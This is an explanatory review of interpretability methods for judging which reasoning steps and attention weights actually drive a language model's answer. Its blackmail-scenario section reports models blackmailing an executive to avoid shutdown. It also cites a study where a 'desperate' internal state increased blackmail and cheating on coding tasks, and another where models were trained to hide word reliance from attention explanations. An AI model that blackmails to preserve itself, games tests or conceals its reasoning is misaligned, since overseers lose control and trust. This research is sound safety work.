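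The answer can also change for reasons other than the loss of the stated fact. Training against one sentence may weaken related knowledge or the model's general understanding of the topic. The constraint limits this damage but doesn't rule it out. The rule for whole traces makes the problem worse for long traces. If unlearning a step had a 5% chance of changing the answer for unrelated reasons, a trace of 20 independent steps would have a 64% chance of counting as faithful even if the model used none of them. Researchers could estimate the actual per-step chance by unlearning unrelated sentences of similar length.

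## Regenerating the reasoning from a step onward

Rewriting or removing a step leaves the model with text it might never have produced. Resampling avoids this by having the model write its own replacement.

1. Cut the trace just before the step and sample 100 rollouts. In each one, the model writes something in place of the step and continues to an answer.
2. Cut the trace just after the step and sample another 100 rollouts.
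3. Compare the two sets of final answers.

The second batch for one step is also the first batch for the next, so each step needs only about 100 new rollouts. The later steps can all change, so the comparison estimates the step's total effect.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had already resampled from single tokens. Starting with one response from GPT-3.5, they tried every sufficiently probable alternative token at each position. They sampled continuations from each alternative and weighted the resulting answers by probability. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until token 34, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of the "forking tokens", where the outcome changed, were words that clearly matter, such as the year in a question about the current head of state.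 Others were punctuation marks, which give little indication of why the outcome changed, so a whole sentence is usually easier to interpret.

### Counterfactual importance

Often the model's replacement repeats the original step in slightly different words, and such rollouts reveal little about what would happen without the step. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts in which the replacement has a different meaning. If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, $A_{S_i}$ the answer when the original stays and $A'_{S_i}$ the answer when the model replaces it, the counterfactual importance is

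$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big],$$

where $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from".

The invented results below are for step 1 of the pencil problem, which is the plan, and a weak model that sometimes starts with the wrong plan and answers 21.

| Rollouts | Number | Answer 31 | Answer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before step 1, model writes the same plan | 80 | 76 | 4 |
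| From before step 1, model writes a different plan | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| From after step 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 |

Without the filter, the experimenter would compare a 77–23 split with a 95–5 split and get a KL divergence of 0.19. With the filter, only the 20 rollouts in the second row count as the alternative, and the importance is

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx -0.15+2.80=2.65.$$

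Early answering showed almost no effect from this plan, because the model could not yet do the arithmetic. Resampling lets the model carry out whichever plan it has chosen before it answers.

To filter the replacements, Bogdan and colleagues use a small separate model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers intended to capture its meaning. They count a replacement as different if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is below 0.8, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different. If a model mostly rephrased itself, a cutoff set at the median would still treat about half of the rephrasings as new ideas.

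Embeddings may also be too coarse to register arithmetic differences. "3 × 12 = 36" and "3 × 12 = 46" differ by one character and probably have similar embeddings, so the filter could discard the replacement that matters most.

### Planning and backtracking

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues applied this measure to the 20 traces that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B generated for ten MATH problems, sampling 100 rollouts per sentence. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight categories by function. Calculations made up 32.7% of sentences, recalled facts 20.1%, plans 15.5%, and expressions of uncertainty (including backtracking) 14.0%.

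Sentences that expressed plans or uncertainty had higher average importance than those that calculated or recalled facts. In the trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 while the model pursued the wrong answer of 20. At sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and expected accuracy rose sharply. Early answering missed this turning point because the model had not yet done the conversion.

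A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern, so the result is less likely to be specific to one model. However, the second experiment used the same ten problems, and both models were trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

Noise and sentence position could both affect the ranking. Calculations leave the model less freedom, so fewer of their replacements pass the filter and their scores are noisier. Noise pushes KL divergence up, so it should raise the scores of calculations and can't explain why plans score higher. Position is a more plausible confounder, because an early sentence has more chance to change the outcome, whatever its function. Sentences that set up the problem come early and had fairly high scores, while statements of the final answer come late and had the lowest.

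The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues count how often a close match to a later sentence appears when the earlier sentence stays, and subtract how often it appears when the model replaces the earlier sentence with something different. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place made the sentence "Starting with the 4's" more likely by 0.39. After calculating a difference of 89, the model wrote that this seemed large, and that sentence made a later decision to go through each step again more likely by 0.32. An earlier sentence adding up the 4s made one of the later checks less likely by 0.22.

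Wei and colleagues object that resampling does not produce scores for pairs of units, which overlooks these sentence-to-sentence scores. They are right that it is less local than their own deletion method. The 0.32 reflects every route by which the remark could lead to the later check, including those through sentences that appear only in some rollouts. Resampling can show that a plan changed the answer, but identifying which later steps carried the effect requires a test that holds some of the text fixed.

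### When a removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't stop the model from writing the same idea later. Suppose a stronger model replaces step 1 of the pencil problem with the wrong plan, gets an odd result, writes "Wait, I should multiply first," and then answers 31. The filter still counts this as a rollout without the plan, since it checks only the sentence at the original position. The plan will seem unimportant, even though the model used it to get the answer.

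Macar and colleagues measure this tendency with a resilience score.

1. Cut the trace at the chosen sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, cut the new trace at that sentence and let the model continue again.
4. Repeat until no close match appears, or until a preset limit.

The score is the number of rounds that the idea survives. Macar and colleagues then calculate a stricter importance measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance. It uses only rollouts in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears at its position or anywhere later in the trace:

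$$\mathrm{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

Suppose 20 of the stronger model's rollouts start with a different plan. In 14 of them the model returns to the right plan and answers 31, and in the other 6 it never does and answers 21. If 95% of rollouts with the original plan end in 31, the ordinary importance is 0.32. The stricter measure uses only the 6 rollouts that never return to the right plan and gives 3.0.

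The stricter measure gives a larger number, but not necessarily a better estimate. It selects rollouts by what the model wrote after the intervention, and those rollouts may differ from the others in more ways than the missing idea. Some sentences also score highly almost by definition. A rollout that never contains anything like "36 − 5 = 31" is unlikely to end in 31, so the step that states the result will score highly whether or not it helped produce it.

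### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues developed these measures for their blackmail scenario, in which a model learns that an executive is about to shut it down. Models that blackmail the executive often write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." These sentences may not be the reason for the blackmail, even though they read like a motive.

They tested four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Ultra and a later version of DeepSeek-R1. For each, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage over the executive, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

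Ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for every kind of sentence, but the new measures, resilience and counterfactual++ importance, differed between them. In all four models, self-preservation sentences were the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of all runs ended in blackmail, a KL divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points in the blackmail rate. Planning sentences had higher importance, and Macar and colleagues report that sentences identifying leverage were also more resilient and more important.

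The high scores for plans are less informative than the low scores for self-preservation. In a typical planning sentence, the model proposes an email threatening to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the shutdown. If nothing like that appears in the reasoning, the model will probably not send such an email. Blackmail has no similar link to sentences about survival, so the stricter measure could have given those sentences either high or low scores.

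A second test supports the finding. Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences, both handwritten and model-generated, at various points in the reasoning, and neither kind had much effect on the blackmail rate. The result for the model-generated sentences is stronger evidence, because handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision even when they had other meanings.

If two outcomes are both common, noise alone produces a divergence of about 0.01. An average well below that may mean that the outcomes hardly varied around these sentences, perhaps because the model had almost settled on blackmail. If so, no single sentence could have had much effect.

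In their abstract, Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about survival are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". That is reasonable for the written sentences, at least in this scenario, but it doesn't show that the models were indifferent to being shut down. Every rollout began with the same emails about the shutdown. Those emails could have both prompted the sentences and influenced the decision to blackmail, and removing the sentences would leave that influence in place. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models. They still consider it suggestive, because a model reasoning about a complicated situation often has to write its goals down to use them.

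Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an internal influence of this kind in a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, where researchers found a pattern of activations that they associate with desperation. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and adding a "calm" pattern lowered it. In coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly, the "desperate" pattern also made cheating more common, sometimes while the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Desperation isn't the same as a wish to survive, and nobody ran this test on Macar and colleagues' four models. But the results show that an internal state can push a model toward blackmail, and that such a state need not be visible in the text.

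### Importance as advantage

Du and colleagues leave out the filter and measure how much a step raises the chance of a particular answer. Let V(s) be the probability of reaching that answer from the text s, and Q(s, a) the probability after the model adds step a. The step's advantage is

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

Du and colleagues mostly track the probability of the answer the model originally gave, and call the change in it self-advantage. In the table for the weak model, the plan raises the probability of the answer 31 from 0.77 to 0.95, so its advantage is 0.18.

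One example comes from a reasoning model working on a competition geometry problem. At step 220, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and that it will check again. At step 305, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look so similar that a reader could easily give them equal weight, but the first did not change the probability of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. The second check uncovered a sign error in the point's position. Language models also do poorly when asked to pick out the important steps.

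Advantage and counterfactual importance can rank steps differently, because advantage depends on how likely the model was to write the step anyway. Du and colleagues prove that if π(a | s) is the probability of writing step a, the gap between writing that step and writing any other is

$$A_{\mathrm{LOO}}(s,a)=\frac{A(s,a)}{1-\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The weak model writes the right plan 80% of the time, so the gap is the advantage of 0.18 divided by the 0.20 chance of writing a different plan. That gives 0.90, the difference between a 95% chance of answering 31 with the right plan and a 5% chance without it. If the model wrote the right plan 98% of the time, the advantage would fall to 0.018 but the gap would still be 0.90. Advantage measures how much the step changed the model's chance of reaching the answer, while the gap measures how much worse the model would have done with a different step.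 Du and colleagues did not measure the gap because that requires deciding when two steps count as different, which is also a problem for Bogdan and colleagues' filter.

### How rare consequential steps are

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its advantage is above 0.1 or below -0.1, and use their changepoint method to find such steps. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 180 mathematics problems, mostly with "thinking mode" off, when the model still writes out its working but far more briefly.

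For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps in one test set were consequential. With thinking mode on, the share was about 0.5%, partly because the traces were longer. Du and colleagues found 2,425 consequential steps in about 1,800 responses without thinking and 617 in 731 responses with it. Both are roughly one per response, although the two sets cover different mixes of problems.

These counts leave out some real influence. Across all the models, the algorithm detected 17,310 jumps in the probability of the original answer. Only 7,563 were both large enough and clear enough to attribute to a single step. A series of small improvements could also take a model from failure to success without any one step qualifying.

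Consequential steps were more common on hard problems. Nearly every response to an AIME problem had at least one, but fewer responses to GSM8K or MATH500 problems did. If a model is already almost certain to answer correctly before it starts reasoning, no step can raise the probability much. Consequential steps also became less common when Du and colleagues added an expert's opinion to questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. The share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses containing one fell from 58% to 15%.

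The kinds of steps that mattered only partly match the results from *Thought Anchors*. In correct responses, expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most likely to be consequential, with or without thinking mode. With thinking mode on, calculations also ranked near the top. In incorrect responses, the step that states the final answer was the most likely to be consequential, whereas Bogdan and colleagues found that such sentences were the least important. Their analysis left out everything after the model had converged on an answer, which probably removed many of those sentences. The studies also differ in their models, how they divide a trace into steps, and whether they filter replacements.

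Du and colleagues also measured the share of responses in which the model was more likely than not to answer correctly from every point in the trace. Thinking mode raised this share from 24% to 61%. They infer that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", which is harder to accept because each rollout includes all the reasoning that the model goes on to write. A high probability at the first step may mean that the model already has the answer, or that it will reliably work it out over the next 300 steps. Resampling can't tell these apart, but making the model answer immediately can.

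### Redundant steps and the cost of sampling

A low score for an individual step is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the step did nothing, or that the model depends on it so heavily that it almost always writes it. When the strong model solves the pencil problem, nearly every rollout from before step 2 will contain 3 × 12 = 36 in some form, so the step's advantage is close to zero and the filter leaves few or no replacements from which to estimate its importance.

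Resampling handles one kind of redundancy better than deletion does. When Nikankin and colleagues intervened on a single important step, the model could still recover the answer from the others. Resampling discards later copies along with the step, so resampling step 3 of the pencil problem also removes the check that repeats the 31. The check itself will still score near zero, because resampling keeps earlier copies and every rollout from before the check already contains step 3.

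All of this takes a great deal of computation. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to studying traces after the fact than to monitoring a model as it runs, and suggest choosing more carefully which positions to resample. They also tried spreading the rollouts over many traces, in an experiment where Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces and sampled just one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters and averaged the change in the "yes" rate within each cluster.

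This gives the typical effect of a kind of sentence, but it can't show whether a given sentence mattered in a particular trace. A reminder in the model's reasoning that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" answers by up to 7.5 percentage points. Although 99% of the traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no", that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision.

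## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Nearly all the experiments so far alter or truncate a trace and then rerun the model, sometimes thousands of times. Attention weights need no extra runs, because a transformer calculates them whenever it processes text. If a large weight on a step meant that the step influenced the answer, an experimenter could find the important steps in a single pass. Researchers have disputed that inference since 2019, first for small recurrent networks and later for transformers.

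### What a weight leaves out

At each position, an attention head computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to i, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. If d is the number of entries in a query, the weights and the output are

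$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{n\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt d)},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The weights depend only on the queries and keys, so they don't reflect the size of the value vectors. Suppose that, as a model answers the pencil problem, one head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token of the prompt and 0.1 to the 31 in step 3. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the 31's has length 5, the first token contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the 31 contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The 31 therefore contributes more than five times as much as the first token, despite having a ninth of the weight.

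Direction matters too, because vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure each token's contribution as

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,v_j).$$

If the two vectors in the example point the same way, the output has length 0.59 and the contributions are 0.15 and 0.85. If they point in opposite directions, the output has length 0.41 and the contributions are −0.22 and 1.22, so the token with nine-tenths of the attention reduces the output's length. This measure covers only what goes into an attention output, which later layers may not use.

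### Why transformers make it harder

By the middle layers, each position holds information from many earlier positions. A head that attends to the 31 in step 3 may be retrieving the number itself or information from the prompt that an earlier layer moved there. Information can also pass from layer to layer without attention, because each layer adds its output to the activations already at a position (the residual connection).

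A transformer also has many attention heads, and averaging their weights hides which ones matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), which reviews the debate, describes an experiment on BERT, a 2018 Google transformer. Michel and colleagues removed its 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Kadem and Zheng also note that such a test can miss redundant heads, just as single-step tests miss overdetermined steps.

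Some tokens, called attention sinks, absorb attention without supplying useful content. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, often on the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes sinks as storing surplus attention while adding nothing to the output, and reports that they did not appear when attention scores no longer depended on one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe a more active role, in which sinks' value vectors oppose those of other tokens and so suppress information. On either account, a large weight on a sink does not mean that the model used the token's meaning.

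Attention sinks are a particular problem in long traces. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found additional sinks in the middle layers of DeepSeek-14B, usually at tokens with little meaning and as late as token 2,768. An experimenter could easily mistake such a token for part of an important step.

### The 2019 dispute

The best-known experiments predate today's language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied networks with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. The tasks included classifying film reviews and medical records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

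Jain and Wallace first compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance, the gradient and the change in the output when they left the word out. Average correlations, measured with Kendall's τ (a rank correlation on the same scale as Spearman's), ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlations with gradients were 0.48 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the BiLSTM mixing information between words before the attention layer.

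They then looked for very different weights that would give almost the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", while the new ones emphasised "was". The network's output was 0.01 both times. Such alternatives were common, although they were harder to find for medical records that the network classified as diabetic, where a few words largely determine the classification.

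Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention weights by setting some of them to zero and rescaling the rest. They used several kinds of network that sorted reviews and questions into five or ten categories. In recurrent networks that attended to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision and removing a random one did not in 8–12% of cases. The reverse happened in about 1–3% of cases, so the weights carried some information. In 84–90% of cases, neither removal changed the decision. This may be because several sentences can each be enough to identify the category, such as when a question is about sport.

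To deal with this overdetermination, Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, then repeated the test in order of gradient. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. In many models, they had to remove a large share of the text in either order before the decision changed, so even a good ranking would not have given a short explanation.

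Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the attention weights they had substituted. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, and no trained network had produced the substitutes. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, which left them a great deal of freedom in choosing them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

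They proposed several checks. One was to give every word the same weight and see whether the network got worse. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01. Those datasets are poor tests of attention, because the network hardly needs it. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points, and on some data this alone made the weights vary considerably. This makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives less surprising, but it also means the weights are not a stable explanation.

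In another check, Wiegreffe and Pinter used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. They compared weights from the original BiLSTM with weights from an adversary, a network trained to make the same predictions as the BiLSTM but with attention as different as possible. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
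|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain useful information about which words matter for a task, but this does not show that a network uses those words. The adversary still had an F1 score of 0.905 on IMDb, although its weights were poor guides for the simpler network. This complicates the defence of attention as explanation, because it shows that a trained network can predict well with attention weights that do not identify the useful words.

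Later work on similar networks found that attention weights explain predictions better under some conditions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) measured how much information each BiLSTM output carried about the prediction. Additive attention, an older form, tended to give higher weights to the more informative outputs, though the ranking became unreliable when weights were close together. Scaled dot-product attention, the version closest to that in transformers, did less well.

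### Correcting the weights in transformers

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced norm-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of its value vector, as in the 0.09 and 0.5 above. They applied it to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's vectors were short where its weights were large, with a correlation of −0.69, so the token contributed little.

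They also trained a German-to-English translation model and tried to use its attention to identify which German word corresponded to each English one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with norm-weighted attention. Correcting for vector length clearly helps, but a word match in a translation is easier to check than the cause of an answer.

Attention rollout addresses the mixing of information across layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights over heads and assume that half of each position's content comes through attention and half through the residual connection. They then multiply the layers together. If $W^{(l)}$ is the table of average weights in layer l and I is the identity matrix, which leaves each position as it was, the calculation is

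$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 W^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}.$$

In a two-layer example, the 31 in step 3 attends to the 36 in step 2 with weight 0.8 at the first layer, and the answer position attends to that 31 with weight 0.9 at the second. All the remaining weight stays at the position it came from, so the answer never attends to the 36 directly. Rollout still assigns the 36 a share of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, because it includes the path through the 31.

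Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key" rather than "cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the correlation with this effect was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as limits on how much information can pass, had a correlation of 0.70.

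The improvement was much smaller for a version of BERT that classified sentiment, where correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In all these models, each token can attend to the whole text. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models where tokens can attend only to earlier ones, such as those that generate text, rollout and flow will be biased towards early tokens unless the experimenter corrects for this.

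*AtMan* (2023) compared rollout on a generative model with its own method, which manipulates attention and observes the effect. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout found the relevant text with a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the AtMan method. Rollout also ignores value vectors and the model's output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through the attention weights, which can differ from how the activations change.

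### Models that hide their attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training objective,

$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{j\in I}\alpha_j\Big),$$

where I is the set of words to hide and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as more attention goes to those words.

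In one task, BERT classified the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. Without the review, its accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing. With ordinary training, 59% of its attention went to the review, and its accuracy was 90.8%. When training also penalized attention to the review, that share fell below 0.01%, but accuracy was still 90.9%.

Simpler networks show how this can happen. Pruthi and colleagues trained two to infer a person's gender from a biography, with a penalty for attending to pronouns. One could not mix information between words, so it made the pronouns' vectors longer to offset their small attention weights. When the researchers set those weights to zero, its accuracy fell to about 50%. The other, a BiLSTM, could copy the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer, and it still classified over 99% of cases correctly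 after the same change. Low attention to a word therefore cannot rule out dependence on it. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, however, so the result doesn't show that language models normally depend on words that get little attention.

### Which claims survive

The experiments are stronger evidence against some claims about attention than others. The weakest claim is that attention gives a plausible account of a model's output, though not necessarily a faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some definitions of explanation require only plausibility, and finding alternative weights doesn't refute this claim. But a plausible explanation can mislead people. Pruthi and colleagues showed three people predictions from models that relied on gender to tell physicians from surgeons. The participants thought gender had influenced 66% of predictions when the original attention was highlighted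 and none when the manipulated attention was, yet they rated the manipulated explanations nearly as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, against 3.00).

The claim that raw weights rank inputs by importance has the weakest support. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested it on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using texts that included GSM8K problems. They ranked tokens by several measures, removed the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and measured the change in perplexity. They excluded sinks because removing them would have distorted the comparison. Contribution weights gave the most accurate ranking, followed by norm-weighted attention and then raw weights. The test measured how well a model predicts a text, so a highly ranked token may have little effect on a final answer.

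Weights over layers can also be a poor guide to what a model's output depends on. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studied a model whose layers take weighted mixtures of earlier layers' outputs. In one kind of layer, removing the source with the largest weight, 0.60, lowered the log probability of the answer by 1.25. Removing the original token embeddings, which had less than half that weight, lowered it by 6.38.

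Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights count against the claim that attention is the only explanation of an output, although Wiegreffe and Pinter never defended that claim. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, try to make the explanation unique again. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 0 and −1. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an output of 0.97, and so do weights of 0.975, 0.02 and 0.005. Naim and Asher remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder efficient attention, which is the same for both sets.

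Naim and Asher tested the idea on networks like those in the 2019 experiments. Replacing the weights with their efficient version hardly changed the predictions, while using a very different efficient version changed them more. But efficient attention is unique only for a given attention output, and later layers can turn different outputs into the same answer. Naim and Asher also argue that efficient attention values are never negative, so they can serve as shares of attention. Their proof fails in the three-token example, where the values are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

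These experiments are consistent with attention being one part of the mechanism. Attention weights determine how much of each value vector a head adds, so they can suggest where a head gets its information. The search for receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few steps of a trace, relies on this more limited claim. Kadem and Zheng likewise recommend using attention patterns to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

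*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) combines norm-weighted attention with interventions on attention heads. For each head, the experimenters copy its output from one run into another and measure the change in the probability of a chosen answer. They multiply this change by the head's norm-weighted attention to each token, then average over examples. A head with no measured effect on the answer therefore adds nothing to a token's score, however strongly it attends to that token. But the intervention tests the head's whole output, so how the score is divided among tokens still depends on the attention weights and the lengths of the value vectors. To confirm that a particular token matters, an experimenter would have to change what the head receives from that token.

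## Attention weights on reasoning steps

Attention weights might help an experimenter choose which reasoning steps to test, though they don't prove that a step influenced the answer. To find out how well attention works as a guide, researchers score the same steps by attention and by intervention, then compare the scores.

### From token weights to step scores

Attention weights run between tokens, so the experimenter first averages them over pairs of steps. If $\alpha_{uv}$ is the weight that token u gives to token v, and $|s_i|$ is the number of tokens in step i, the average weight from step i to an earlier step j is

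$$M_{ij}=\frac{1}{|s_i|\,|s_j|}\sum_{u\in s_i}\sum_{v\in s_j}\alpha_{uv}.$$

Here is an invented matrix for one head and the pencil trace, in thousandths.

| Attention from | To step 1 (plan) | To step 2 (36) | To step 3 (31) | To step 4 (check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 6 | | | |
| Step 3 | 5 | 10 | | |
| Step 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | |
| Answer | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The simplest score for a step is the average of its column, which gives 4.5, 4, 5.5 and 9. The check scores highest, but only because the answer directly follows it. In every row, the largest weight is on the step just before. Without these weights, the first three steps score 4, 1 and 3, the check has no score, and the plan scores highest.

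The experimenter can also compare each weight with the average for pairs of steps the same distance apart. The weights between steps two apart are 5, 1 and 3, which average 3, and those between steps three apart are 3 and 1, which average 2. Only one pair is four apart, so it has no comparison. The plan's weights are above average by 2 and 1, which average to a corrected score of +1.5. Step 2 scores −1.5 and step 3 scores 0.

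Bogdan and colleagues leave out the four sentences after each sentence they score, but make no further correction for position. They describe two remaining effects. A late sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but the sentences after it are all fairly close, which raises it. The researchers see no reason for these effects to cancel out, although exploratory checks gave no sign that position had invalidated their findings.

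Repetition can also distort the scores. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), which scores steps by the attention they get from the end of the answer, reports that attention tends to go to the later of two steps with the same content. If the pencil trace states 31 twice, step 3 may get a low score even though the model calculated the number there. The paper also notes that scores in a single trace vary with its length and structure, and are more meaningful when averaged over many examples.

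### Receiver heads

The matrix differs from head to head, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads. Bogdan and colleagues looked for those that concentrate their attention on a few sentences, which they call receiver heads. They measured concentration by kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. If a head gives n sentences the column scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation σ,

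$$\mathrm{kurtosis}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{r_j-\bar r}{\sigma}\Big)^4.$$

Suppose a trace has twenty sentences. If one has a high score and the other nineteen share the same low score, the kurtosis is about 18. If ten share the high score and ten share the low score, it is 1. Kurtosis doesn't depend on the total amount of attention, so a head that gives nearly all its attention to the prompt could still count as a receiver head because of how it distributes the rest.

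Some heads played this role fairly consistently. Heads' kurtosis scores on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. But randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement is common to attention heads in general and may come partly from sentence position.

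Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. This partly matches the resampling results, in which plans and expressions of uncertainty also ranked above calculations, but self-checks had low counterfactual importance for the final answer.

Bogdan and colleagues also ran the traces through the base version of Qwen-14B, which had not been trained to reason. The most attended sentences got 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. They call the conclusion that reasoning training narrows attention "somewhat tenuous", since they found no such difference for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The base model was also processing text that another model had written, which could have affected its attention.

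### Removing the heads

To test whether receiver heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues switched them off while the model attempted 32 MATH problems 16 times each. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. Accuracy with all heads working was 64.1%.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
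| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 heads, whether receiver heads or others, made no significant difference. At 512 heads, the two conditions differed significantly, by about ten points (p = 0.02). Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but only when over a quarter of the model's heads are off. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give the model many chances to correct its errors.

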